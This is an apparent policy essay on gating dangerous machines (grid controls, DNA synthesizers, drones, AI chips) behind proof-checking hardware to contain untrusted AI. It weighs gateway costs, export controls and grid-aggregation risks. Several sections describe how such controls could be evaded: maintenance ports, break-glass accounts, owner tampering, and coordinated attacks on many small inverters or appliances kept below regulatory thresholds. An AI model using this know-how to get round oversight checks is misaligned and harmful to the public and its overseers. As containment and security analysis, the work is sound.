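Tsang and Smith give a 10 ms limit for some protection messages within a substation. A 9,600-baud line can't meet that limit even without a gateway, because a 20-byte message takes about 20 ms to cross it, so YASIR's 18 ms delay at that speed isn't what rules the line out. At 115,200 baud, the message and YASIR's delay together take a little over 3 ms, which meets the 10 ms limit and just misses the 3 ms one. More recent prototypes on cheap processor boards have authenticated messages in under 2 ms over faster networks, so processing speed seems to be becoming less of a problem, at least for authentication.

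Utilities have been slow to adopt secure communication even when it doesn't require a separate device. DNP3, a protocol common in the electricity industry, has a version with authentication, and the IEC 62351 family of standards adds security to several of the industry's other protocols. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted CISA in February 2026 as saying that secure versions of industrial protocols had been available "for over two decades" without wide adoption.

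Operators in five sectors, including water and energy, told CISA that upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the original component, sometimes plus a licence fee, according to Help Net Security. Most of the operators found it hard to manage the digital certificates that identify devices, and some worried that an expired certificate could block a critical safety message. CISA notes that even when newer equipment supports the secure features, operators often leave them disabled so that the equipment works more easily with other devices.

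This history is a bad sign for voluntary proof-gating. Besides the key that authentication needs for each device, a proof-checking gateway for the waterworks would need a model of the pump, the pipe and the valve, which someone would have to revise whenever the plant changed. A mandate could force faster adoption, and new attacks might change how operators weigh the cost. But the practical problems, such as incompatible products and emergency commands blocked by mistake, would be the same under a mandate.

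### One-way links and disconnection

A data diode, or one-way gateway, is a much simpler device that can enforce one rule very well. Its hardware lets data flow in only one direction, so it doesn't have to check proofs or apply a complicated rule that could contain mistakes. A power station can use one to send measurements to head office while making it physically impossible for head office, or anyone who has broken into its network, to send a command back over that link.

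The diode can't distinguish a good command from a bad one. If a remote controller needs to operate the machine, the owner has to provide some inward route, and bad commands can come in that way too. NCSC warns against installing two diodes facing opposite ways and letting ordinary software on the trusted side process what comes in. Chan and Zhou compare diodes with another option for old systems, which is to detect false commands and respond to them. This keeps two-way communication, but it suits a slowly filling tank better than a machine that can do irreversible damage in a second.

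Governments have also started telling operators to prepare to disconnect altogether. In July 2026, CISA and its Australian counterpart published *CI Fortify*, which explains how to isolate vital OT and the systems it depends on. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote in *Joint guidance on isolating vital systems* that operators should be ready to stay cut off from the internet and other networks "for an extended period". In *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, encouraged its members to map every connection first, including the ones their vendors use, and to keep a printed copy of the plan.

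Isolation could protect a plant well during an attack by a remote AI, provided the attacker isn't already inside. It is less useful for everyday proof-gating, which aims to let an untrusted AI run equipment safely, because a disconnected AI can't run the plant at all.

### Routes around the box

A gateway controls only the traffic that passes through it. If it sits at the edge of a waterworks, a hijacked computer inside can still send commands straight to the pump. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* describes CISA's planning scenario, in which attackers already have some access to the operational technology (OT) network. To stop such attackers, the pump and every other dangerous machine each need a gateway directly in front of them.

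Technicians may also use the machine's own control panel, connect through a maintenance port, or bring updates on a USB stick. Engineers can protect some of these routes. *Cyber Security for Utility Operation* (2005) reports on a project that developed authentication for maintenance ports as well as communication links, and evaluated it with two American utilities. For obsolete systems, however, NCSC suggests that it may be appropriate to allow administration only by someone physically at the equipment. This is sensible protection against remote attackers, but someone could still bribe or deceive the technician.

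Operators also want a way past the gateway in an emergency. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable", because an access control that locks out an operator during an accident could get people killed. Emergency accounts, often called break-glass accounts, bypass normal controls. NCSC wants any attempt to use one to trigger the highest-level alarm. The alarm may bring help quickly, but it doesn't block the command, so a gateway with such an account deliberately violates Anderson's requirement that the check always run.

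The gateway can become a target too. NCSC warns that devices connecting many machines are valuable to attackers, and that an insecure gateway can give them lasting access to the network. NCSC therefore wants operators to update boundary devices routinely and replace them before support ends.

All these routes are more serious if the owner is the attacker. YASIR's security model assumes that nobody physically tampers with the modules or the machines, which is reasonable when a utility is defending its own substation. But someone alone with the old university synthesizer could remove the gateway and connect a computer directly. Seals and inspections might reveal this afterwards. To prevent it, an engineer would have to alter the synthesizer so that it couldn't run without the gateway, which is a bigger job than adding a device to the cable.

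Many machines have no network port. A regulator could require a lock on the power supply, but it could control only when the machine runs. It could not detect which sequence a user had typed into a synthesizer or what shape a workshop tool was cutting.

### Comparing the cost with replacement

Gateways still look like good value for fixed plants with cooperative owners. If AGA-12's price of under $600 covers one module, the hardware for both ends of a million links would cost less than $1.2 billion, before installation and upkeep. Replacing the controllers would require buying a million new ones and stopping many of the plants while engineers fitted them.

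A retrofit could also be much faster, because it doesn't have to wait for old controllers to wear out. Its pace depends on how quickly people can design, build and fit the gateways. Industrial gateways seem closer to train control than to cockpit doors, because they have to support many protocols and operators can't easily take the equipment out of service.

The engineering for each site would probably be the expensive part. If 100,000 plants each needed two weeks of an engineer's time to model the machines and check the rules, that would take about 4,000 years of labour. AI tools that write specifications and proofs could reduce this considerably, though people would still have to confirm that each model matches the actual pumps and valves.

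NCSC treats network controls around obsolete equipment as temporary and tells operators to set a timetable for replacing it. That seems right for a waterworks, where a gateway can block most dangerous remote commands until the owner can install something better during a planned shutdown. But a gateway offers little protection, even temporarily, against someone who has a synthesizer and wants to misuse it.

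## Which devices should be gated first, and is that enough?

It makes sense to start with machines that could each cause a catastrophe, such as nuclear weapons and DNA synthesizers, especially since there are few enough that a mandate could reach most of them. But this would still leave ungated machines that are harmless individually but dangerous in large numbers. For example, an attacker who switched off 300,000 home solar systems at once might remove as much power from the grid as shutting down a large power station would.

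### The proponents' order of priority

Tegmark and Omohundro would gate nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then AI chips and their factories and supply chains. Each device's specification would be as strict as its risk requires.

Nuclear weapons would be easy to find, since nine governments own all of the roughly 12,000 warheads. Getting those governments to use the safeguard properly may be harder. Tegmark and Omohundro repeat a claim that, for 15 years, the code protecting American nuclear missiles against an unauthorised launch was 00000000. The US Air Force has denied this. If the claim is true, the people in charge of the code had made it useless as a safeguard.

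Unlike the other devices on the list, GPUs are there because a dangerous AI needs chips to run. A chip can't hurt anyone directly, and Tegmark and Omohundro write that the computations of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human abilities) are dangerous only when they lead to harmful actions. But a rule on chips could stop a dangerous AI whether it planned to use a synthesizer, a drone or a stolen password. Such a rule is easier to enforce because only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

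### Gating at the point of action

In his later essay, Omohundro gives more weight to the machines and services through which an AI acts. One of his examples is AlphaGo, DeepMind's superhuman Go program. It pursues a goal very capably but poses no risk to people because it can only place stones on a board.

For more capable AI systems, he suggests checks by the companies that carry out their actions. Drone and robot makers could stop any AI from controlling their machines unless it has a provenance record, a reliable history of who made the model and who changed it. Social media sites, email services and software providers could ask for the same record before they let anyone post or download a model or its output. Cloud companies could record a hash of each model made on their servers. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

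Provenance is a weaker check than proof. A provenance record can help investigators find out who built the AI that flew a drone into a crowd, but it doesn't stop the drone. Omohundro offers provenance mainly as a way to make liability law workable, and says that preventing harm needs a much more radical change, which provable contracts are meant to provide.

Gates on actions work best against physical harm, partly because their rules are easier to write than rules for computation. The rule for a synthesizer can require a signature for each sequence. A GPU does similar arithmetic for a video game, a weather forecast and a plan for an attack, so its rule has to distinguish safe programs from unsafe ones in general. But an AI needs no special actuator to steal passwords or spread lies. It can use any computer with an internet connection, and the only gates in its way are at the services it passes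 through.

### Four criteria for ranking devices

A regulator choosing where to start could ask, for each type of device, how much harm an attack with it could do at worst, how many exist, how many companies make them, and how easily an attacker could use something else instead. The answers below are rough, and the numbers of devices and makers are only orders of magnitude.

| Device | Worst-case harm | Devices in use | Makers | Ease of substitution |
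|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesizers | A pandemic | Thousands | Dozens | Moderate, since old machines still work |
| Grid controls | A long blackout across a region | Millions of components, but far fewer major control centres | Dozens | Low, since the attacker has to affect that particular grid |
| Drones | Many deaths in one place, or more with a biological weapon | Millions | Hundreds, plus hobbyists | High, since people can build their own |
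| AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) | As bad as whatever the AI can do | Millions | A few for the most advanced | Moderate, since weaker chips can do some of the work |
| General-purpose robots | Limited today, severe if they can run laboratories and factories | Thousands, possibly many millions later | Dozens | High for now, since people can do the same tasks |

DNA synthesizers rank near the top because their misuse could cause extreme harm and the number of machines is manageable. AI accelerators are also a good early target, mainly because so few companies make them. Drones rank lower because a mandate on manufacturers would miss home-built ones.

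A mandate for general-purpose robots would cost little now because few are in use, and it would prevent a large stock of old machines from building up, even though robots seem a low priority judged by current harm. Suppose there are 10,000 robots today and the number doubles every year. A rule on new robots would leave 10,000 without a checker if it started now, and 320,000 if it started in five years. A regulator should therefore consider how fast a class of device is growing as well as how dangerous it is.

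Gating grid controls gives the defender an unusual advantage, because someone who wants to black out Texas has to act on the Texas grid and can't import an ungated copy of it. But they may not have to attack the utility's own equipment, because millions of other devices connect to the same grid.

### How the North American grid ranks its control systems

Grid regulators have already had to decide which computers need the most protection. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the bulk power system, which consists of the large power stations and the high-voltage lines that carry their output. In 2013 the US energy regulator, FERC, approved a NERC scheme with three levels of impact. NERC's *CIP-002-8*, a version that NERC's board adopted in December 2024, keeps those levels. These are some of its criteria:

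| Level | Control systems that qualify |
|---|---|
| High | Control centres that coordinate reliability across a region, or balance supply and demand for at least 3,000 MW of generation |
| Medium | Systems shared by generating units that total at least 1,500 MW at one plant; control centres operating at least 1,500 MW of generation; automatic schemes that can disconnect at least 300 MW of demand |
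| Low | Other systems at the power stations, substations and control centres within the standard's scope |

Under the criterion for power plants, a shared system is medium-impact only if it could disrupt units totaling at least 1,500 MW within 15 minutes. If a plant has two 800 MW units with separate controls, neither set of controls is medium-impact under this criterion because each can affect only 800 MW, but a single system that could stop both units in that time would be.

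This gives owners a good reason to separate their systems, since an intruder who gets into one can then do less damage. It also gives them a reason to argue about definitions. NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval of Interpretation* asked FERC to settle what "shared" meant in an earlier version, and the newer text refers to "each discrete shared" system.

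The standard does add up smaller pieces in some cases. A substation gets 700 points for each line between 200 and 299 kilovolts, and becomes medium-impact above 3,000 points if it connects to at least three other stations. A substation with only such lines therefore needs at least five. The standard also adds up generation when one control centre operates several plants. Power Magazine describes the 1,500 MW test for that total as the critical threshold for most generation control facilities.

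A proof-gating regime could copy much of this. The thresholds are public numbers that an owner can check, and they direct the most effort to the systems that could do the most damage. The weakness is that owners must identify each site that contains a low-impact system but, as ReliabilityFirst's *CIP low impact from the ground up* explains, don't have to list the systems themselves. That saves a lot of paperwork, but a regulator who later wanted to gate those systems would first have to find them.

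### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that sell synthetic DNA already operate a gate, though it relies on human judgement instead of proof. They compare the sequence a customer orders with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, staff check who the customer is and why they want the DNA, then fill or refuse the order.

Much of this screening is voluntary. The members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group formed in 2009, have agreed to screen their orders and say they represent about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. But a malicious buyer can look for a seller that doesn't screen, so the chance that his order is checked is lower than 80 percent.

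The US government has relied on its power as a funder. In 2024, the White House science office published a framework that told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen. It covered orders of at least 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA, and the minimum was due to fall to 50 in October 2026. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new framework. He also asked for a plan to extend screening to research without federal funding, which the 2024 framework didn't cover.

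Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed binding rules as part of its Biotech Act, but these have no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states agree on them.

Benchtop synthesizers, which let a laboratory make DNA in-house, are harder to cover because no outside company sees each order. Under the American framework and the British guidance, manufacturers should check who is buying the machines and build screening into them. A synthesizer that blocks dangerous sequences is close to a gated device, although it compares sequences instead of verifying a proof.

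Screening also shows why judging each request separately can be a mistake. A company sees only its own orders, so it may miss a pattern that would be obvious to someone who saw every company's orders. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for companies to share data to help them identify malicious customers.

### When harmless devices add up

The problem of adding up is easiest to quantify on the grid. A solar inverter converts the current from solar panels into the kind the grid uses. If a home inverter can supply 5 kW, then

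300,000 × 5 kW = 1,500,000 kW = 1,500 MW,

which is the size at which a power plant's shared controls become medium-impact under NERC's standard. The inverters wouldn't count at all, because they connect to local distribution networks, and homeowners aren't among the companies the standard applies to. An inverter manufacturer that can update all 300,000 machines over the internet isn't on the list either, unless it also does one of the listed jobs, such as operating generators on the bulk system.

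This calculation holds only if every inverter is running at full power. If they were running at 60 percent of capacity, an attacker would need 500,000 of them to remove 1,500 MW. At night the panels produce no power, so there would be none to remove.

Proof checkers wouldn't solve this if each rule considered only one home. Suppose an inverter's specification says that it never supplies more than 5 kW and may disconnect at any time. Both parts are sensible for a single house, which does no harm when it stops exporting power. But all 300,000 inverters could then disconnect in the same second, each with a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro say that verifying critical infrastructure should cover how systems fit together as well as each system. For the inverters, that would mean modelling the grid and everyone who can command a large part of it.

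European solar companies take the possibility seriously. Their trade body, SolarPower Europe, commissioned the report *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* from DNV, a risk consultancy. According to Euronews (2025), DNV found that a targeted attack on 3 GW of capacity could seriously affect Europe's grid, and that more than a dozen manufacturers each control well over that amount. At 5 kW each, 3 GW is 600,000 inverters. Energy Global's *New report* notes that current security efforts concentrate on traditional infrastructure such as large, centralised power plants.

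### Could household devices cause a blackout?

Attackers could also change how much electricity people use. In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated an attacker taking over many internet-connected appliances and switching them on together. They counted an air conditioner as 1 kW and an electric water heater as 5 kW. They estimated that 17.5 million North American homes had smart thermostats in 2018. If each thermostat controlled two air conditioners, the thermostats controlled 35 GW in total, or about 7 percent of peak winter demand in the US.

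Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment. If demand suddenly rises, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. Below a certain frequency, safety equipment disconnects the generators to protect them, which makes the shortage worse. Extra demand can also overload a power line. When safety equipment disconnects that line, its power shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn.

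Soltan and colleagues tested the first effect on a small standard model with 315 MW of demand. A 30 percent jump in demand disconnected all the generators. Causing that jump would take about 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 water heaters. They tested the second on a detailed model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008. A rise of only 1 percent caused 263 lines to fail and cut off 86 percent of demand. That rise would take about 210,000 air conditioners, or about 1.5 for every 100 Polish households.

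These results depend on some assumptions that favor the attacker. The attacker already controls the appliances when the simulation begins. The appliances must also be on the same grid, whereas a criminal network of hacked devices may be spread around the world. Soltan and colleagues acknowledge that air conditioners take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, which makes a sudden jump in demand harder to produce. They also say they didn't fully model the controls that limit damage after a first failure, so the chain of line failures may be a worst case.

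Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, included those controls in their model. They simulated a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. They modeled the time each relay takes to react, as well as under-frequency load shedding, which automatically disconnects preselected groups of customers when the frequency drops too far. This reduces demand before the generators have to disconnect.

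Repeating the earlier attacks caused no blackout in this model, so Huang and colleagues designed stronger ones. Even the most powerful attack, which used more than 8 million air conditioners, only split the grid into separate islands or made it disconnect some customers. Their study is more convincing about large modern grids because the protections it adds are standard equipment. But many people could still lose power without a system blackout, and Huang and colleagues warn that the islands would be more vulnerable to the next failure.

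Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022), in *MaDIoT 2.0*, agreed that indiscriminate attacks mostly fail in simulation, but found that an attacker with good information about the grid could do considerably better with fewer devices. A capable AI seems more likely to be that kind of attacker. Route Fifty (2019) reported that an official at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory considered an attack unlikely but thought the likelihood could increase.

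The reassuring result depends on load shedding and other protections working as designed, so a regulator should gate that equipment before trying to reach every air conditioner. NERC's criteria are consistent with this order, since they classify an automatic load-shedding scheme as medium-impact at 300 MW, a fifth of the threshold for a power plant.

### An attack on many small sites

A real attack on many small generators at once has since taken place. On 29 December 2025, attackers targeted more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Poland was having snowstorms and low temperatures at the time. In its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, concluded that the attackers' only aim was destruction and compared the attacks to arson.

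ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* (2026) put the affected capacity at about 1.2 GW, roughly 5 percent of the national total and an average of about 40 MW per site. If Poland used the American criteria, a site of that size would fall far below the 1,500 MW threshold for a plant, and even the sites' combined capacity would be below it.

The attackers permanently damaged some equipment but failed to affect electricity generation or distribution, according to Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026). So the attack is evidence that someone will go after dozens of small sites together, but not that doing so brings down a grid. In August, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the same campaign had also hit a second heat and power plant, an attack that took investigators more than three months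 to analyse.

### Ranking fleets instead of devices

One way to deal with aggregation is to apply the threshold to everything an attacker could control through a single weakness. Let *k* be a weakness, such as a stolen password for a manufacturer's update server, and let D(*k*) be the devices it would give the attacker. If device *i* has a capacity of *p*ᵢ and is running at a fraction *u*ᵢ of it, the power at stake is

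H(*k*) = Σ *p*ᵢ*u*ᵢ, summed over the devices in D(*k*).

A regulator could require strict protection wherever H(*k*) might exceed 1,500 MW. A server that controls 300,000 inverters of 5 kW would reach the threshold at full output, while one that controls 40,000 would reach only 200 MW. The rule would extend what NERC already does for control centres to companies that don't see themselves as power station operators.

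It also gives Omohundro's idea of gates at service providers a clear use. Putting a checker in a dozen manufacturers' control systems is far easier than putting one in millions of homes. The checker could reject any command that would disconnect more than a set amount of power at once. SolarPower Europe recommends a related but cruder limit, under which companies could control fleets of small rooftop systems only from places with security equivalent to the EU's. But a gate at the manufacturer's server wouldn't stop an attacker who found a flaw in the inverters and reached them directly. A limit on each manufacturer also wouldn't stop an attacker who broke into several and stayed just below the limit at each.

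A rule inside each device could cover those cases without information about other devices. Suppose every inverter had to wait a random time of up to 15 minutes before acting on a remote command to disconnect. If 300,000 received the command together, about 20,000 would disconnect each minute. The grid would lose 100 MW a minute instead of 1,500 MW in a second, which would give operators time to start other generators. The rule would need an exception for electrical faults, when an inverter has to disconnect immediately to protect people working on the line, and an attacker might try to fake a fault. It also wouldn't apply to the millions of inverters already on roofs unless their makers could update them securely.

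Grid operators can also make the grid less sensitive to such attacks. In a later paper, Soltan and colleagues developed two methods for setting generators' output so that a sudden change in demand doesn't overload the lines. On a standard test model of the New England grid, the methods protected against demand changes of up to 8 percent at each location, and raised operating costs by at most 6 percent with one method and 2 percent with the other. These costs would be ongoing, but the operator wouldn't need to gate any household devices.

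## Do controls on advanced chipmaking reach older kinds of chip?

Today's controls on advanced chipmaking barely affect the production of older kinds of chip. So few companies can make the chips behind the most capable AI systems that governments could plausibly force all of them to ship only certified ones. But drones, valves and DNA synthesizers run on much older kinds of chip, which many companies make in many countries.

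### The chokepoint reply

Uncertified AI chips can stay on sale indefinitely only if someone keeps making them, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro plan to secure the factories and supply chains behind GPUs as well as the GPUs themselves. Some stages of AI accelerator production have only one to three important suppliers in the world. If the only supplier at one stage dealt only with factories that put a proof checker in every accelerator, nobody could make a new accelerator without one. The regime wouldn't need to control the other stages, just as it wouldn't need to control every step of making a virus.

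| Stage | Main suppliers | Controls by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML | No sales to China |
| Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines | Mostly ASML | No sales of top-end models to China |
| Leading-edge foundries | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | US licence to ship advanced chips, unless the designer qualifies |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | US export controls since December 2024 |
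| Chip design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | US halted sales to China for several weeks in 2025, then allowed them again |

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns onto a wafer, the silicon disc that a factory cuts into chips. EUV machines print the finest patterns, and the Dutch company ASML is their only supplier, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Because of this reliance on one company, lithography is the tightest bottleneck in the chipmaking supply chain.

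Foundries are factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The industry names each generation of manufacturing process, or node, in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer nodes. The market researcher TrendForce counts 16 nm and below as advanced. Its *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024) puts Taiwan's share of advanced foundry capacity at 66 percent, Korea's at 11 percent, the US's at 10 percent and China's at 9 percent. SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025) reports that the American share may reach 28 percent by 2030. That would spread the chokepoint over more countries but hardly any more companies, since TSMC, Samsung and Intel are building most of the new American plants.

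High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data very quickly. The US brought it under export control with a rule described in ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*.

### Export controls in late 2026

Governments have used these chokepoints to keep chips from China. Nobody has yet used them to require a proof checker, but a new American rule comes fairly close to what such a requirement would need. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that since 19 November 2026, foundries and packaging companies anywhere in the world have needed a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the US has approved or authorised the chip's designer. A foundry therefore has to know who designed these chips before it ships them. A certification regime could add a test of the design itself.

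Congress may go further. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, though none was yet law. One of them, the Chip Security Act, concerns ways to tell which country an exported chip ends up in. If it passes, American law will require AI chips to have a security function before they can be exported, which is a small step towards certified hardware.

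The MATCH Act, another of the three, concerns the older DUV machines. The Dutch government blocked EUV sales to China in 2019, and Chinese factories bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The factories can use these machines to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI processors, by exposing each wafer several times. As introduced, the bill would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions and would end servicing of machines already in China. The Dutch government has rejected it as an intrusion on its sovereignty.

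The Ascend chips show that Chinese factories can already make AI chips despite the controls, but less efficiently. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites industry insiders who estimate that only about 40 percent of the chips on a wafer work when a factory uses this method, compared with the usual 80 percent. A Chinese factory therefore needs about twice as many wafers for the same output, and each wafer takes longer because of the repeated exposures.

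The leak could widen or narrow. Without ASML's maintenance, yields in Chinese factories would start to degrade within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+, which makes restricting servicing more effective than restricting new sales. But Chinese toolmakers' share of sales in their home market rose from less than 10 percent to more than 25 percent in the five years to 2026, according to an estimate reported by Hindustan Times, and a ban would probably speed that up. Still, a rule that covered TSMC, Samsung and Intel would cover most of the world's new AI computing power for some years.

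### The chips that run machines

The chip that controls a drone's rotors is usually a microcontroller, a small computer with its own memory and connections for sensors and motors. It signals power chips to switch the current on and off. In comments to the US government, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the American chipmakers' trade body, said that microcontrollers for cars typically use processes between 22 and 90 nm. Most of that range counts as mature, which usually means 28 nm and above.

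Mature chips made up 88 percent of the chips sold worldwide in 2023 but only 40 percent of sales by value, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026). No country has a dominant share of the capacity to make them. The first four rows below come from the Semiconductor Industry Association, and the last row is the remainder.

| Region | Share of mature-node capacity, 2015 | Share, 2023 |
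|---|---|---|
| China | 19% | 33% |
| Japan | 19% | 15% |
| Europe | 15% | 14% |
| United States | 14% | 12% |
| Everyone else, including Taiwan and Korea | 33% | 26% |

Taiwan's share of mature capacity is much larger if one counts only foundries. It had 49 percent of mature foundry capacity in 2023 and China had 29 percent, according to TechPowerUp's *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (2023). Foundry figures leave out the many companies that make mature chips in their own factories. In the US, such companies have about 86 percent of the mature capacity. A rule for foundries, like the November one, would therefore miss a large part of the industry.

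Most of the growth is also in China. World capacity rose from 6 million to 8.5 million wafers a month between 2015 and 2023, and China accounted for 1.8 million of that increase, growing from 1.2 million to 3 million. TSMC plans to reduce some of its mature capacity, and TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs Set Stage* (2026) forecasts that Chinese foundries will benefit from orders that other companies turn away.

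The controls on advanced chips have probably contributed to China's faster investment in mature nodes. SemiMedia, reporting forecasts by the research firm IDC, links that investment to China's limited access to leading-edge nodes. A policy that makes AI accelerators easier to certify may therefore make other chips harder to certify.

Controls on advanced chipmaking generally don't affect older chips. The MATCH Act is the main exception because it covers DUV machines, which factories use to make both. Hindustan Times says China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips and could not expand that production without new machines. A ban on new machines would limit growth but leave existing capacity in place. A ban on servicing would also affect existing production lines, and the resulting shortages would hurt carmakers and appliance makers worldwide.

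### How hard would it be to certify microcontrollers?

The cost of the checkers themselves might be bearable. The industry ships roughly 30 billion microcontrollers a year. If a proof checker and tamper protection added 10 cents to each, the total would be $3 billion a year, which is small next to the value of the machines they control. (Ten cents is a guess, and it would still be a steep increase on a part that often costs less than a dollar.)

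The market is also more concentrated than the spread of factories suggests. Infineon, NXP, Renesas, STMicroelectronics and Microchip earn most of the world's microcontroller revenue, and all five are headquartered in Europe, Japan or the US. A mandate on those five could cover a large share of new chips. But a buyer who wanted to avoid the checker could switch to a Chinese microcontroller more easily than a chipmaker could replace ASML, because some Chinese microcontrollers are close substitutes for popular Western ones.

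Deciding what the checker should check is a harder problem. The company that makes a microcontroller doesn't know whether a customer will put it in a washing machine or a drone, and "spin this motor at 6,000 rpm" is a normal command for both. A useful rule has to describe the finished machine, so someone would have to load the rule after the chip left the factory. A chip plant therefore couldn't guarantee that the rule was sensible, even if it could guarantee that a checker was present.

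Power chips such as diodes and transistors have no processor or memory to run a checker, so a regime would have to let people buy them freely and rely on a checker in the controller that switches them.

### The US survey and tariff on Chinese chips

A mandate would also require manufacturers to know which chips are in their products, and many don't. In 2024 the US Commerce Department surveyed 97 companies with nearly $3 trillion in combined annual revenue. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, 44 percent couldn't tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese-owned foundries. Another 38 percent knew that some did, and only 17 percent could say that none did.

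Such chips were only about 2.8 percent of the total by count, but they were in at least two-thirds of the products. This is less odd than it looks. If Chinese chips were scattered at random, the chance that a product with *n* chips contained at least one would be

1 − 0.972ⁿ,

which is 94 percent for a product with 100 chips. The average car in the survey had more than 1,700.

The companies didn't know because they often bought through distributors, suppliers treated the details as trade secrets, and chips frequently have no visible mark to show which factory made them. A proof-gating regime would have an easier task in one respect, because it would need to identify only the few chips that can command a dangerous part of the machine, such as a car's brakes but not its seat heater. But someone would have to sort those chips from the other 1,700, and the buyers evidently can't do it from their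 current records.

American trade policy shows that taxing bare chips gives a government little leverage. In December 2025, after a year's investigation, the U.S. Trade Representative's *Notice of Action* (2025) found that China's drive to dominate the chip industry was unreasonable and burdened American commerce. It added a new tariff to the existing 50 percent one, but the new rate is 0 percent until 23 June 2027, when it will rise to a level not yet announced. The new tariff covers silicon, wafers, transistors, processors, controllers and other components, but not a Chinese microcontroller already soldered into an imported drone.

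The Congressional Research Service says Congress could consider a tariff on embedded Chinese chips, but customs officers would need the information that 44 percent of the surveyed companies lacked. From December 2027, a separate law will bar federal agencies from buying products that contain chips from certain Chinese firms, so suppliers to the government will have to find out whether their products do. That could produce better records than any survey has. Those records still wouldn't be enough for certification, because a chip's origin doesn't establish whether it checks proofs.

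### The Nexperia dispute

In October 2025, a dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia showed how little Europe knew about its supply of basic chips. Nexperia is a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, and it makes more than 100 billion parts a year, mostly diodes, transistors and simple logic chips that cost a few cents each. The Dutch government feared that Wingtech would move technology and production out of Europe, so at the end of September it used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to take control over major decisions at the company. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which finished around 70 percent of the company's products, including many that began as wafers in Germany and Britain.

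Within weeks, carmakers warned that they would have to stop production, and Honda halted a plant in Mexico. Most of these companies had never bought directly from Nexperia, so they had to ask their suppliers, who in turn had to ask their own, which components contained Nexperia parts. China began to allow some exports in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on the 19th.

The government had intervened to protect the supply of chips, but its intervention nearly disrupted car production. This suggests that it did not know well who depended on the company, although it may simply have misjudged how Beijing would react. Either way, the dispute is a warning for anyone planning to refuse uncertified mature chips at the border. A regulator who did that without knowing which factories needed them could stop a car plant over a part worth a few cents, and would then face heavy pressure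 to grant exemptions.

### Could older chips run advanced AI?

Mature chips already control dangerous machines, so they matter even if they are too slow for advanced AI. A data centre full of certified accelerators could fly a drone whose microcontroller is 15 years old. But the speed of old chips does matter for the chokepoint reply, since someone cut off from advanced accelerators might try to build AI chips on a 28 nm process instead.

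Google's first TPU, an AI accelerator that it began using in 2015, was made on a 28 nm process. The table compares its published specifications with those of Nvidia's H100, which was introduced in 2022 and uses a 4 nm-class process.

| | Google's first TPU | Nvidia H100 | TPUs needed to match one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 92 trillion | 1,979 trillion | 22 |
| Data read from memory per second | 34 GB | 3,350 GB | 99 |
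| Maximum power | 75 W | 700 W | – |

Matching the H100's arithmetic speed would take 22 of the old chips, which would draw 1.65 kW, or 2.4 times as much power. But a language model has to read its parameters from memory for each new piece of text, so memory speed is often the tighter limit. Matching the H100's memory speed would take 99 chips and about 7.4 kW, nearly 11 times as much power. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about $5,900 a year for each H100 replaced. This is a serious disadvantage for a business, but perhaps not for a government that can't buy H100s.

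Matching a cluster of 100,000 H100s would take about 9.9 million of the old chips. Around 177 of them fit on a wafer, and with an 80 percent yield about 142 would work, so the order would require some 70,000 wafers. That is less than 1 percent of the world's monthly mature-node capacity. Power would be the more obvious obstacle. The old chips alone would draw about 740 MW, compared with 70 MW for the H100s.

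These figures overstate what the old chips could do in some ways. They assume that 9.9 million chips can share work as efficiently as 100,000, but the chips would spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. Google's chip could also only run trained models, and training needs more precise arithmetic and far more communication between chips. The newest accelerators far outperform the H100, too. So training a frontier model this way looks extremely difficult.

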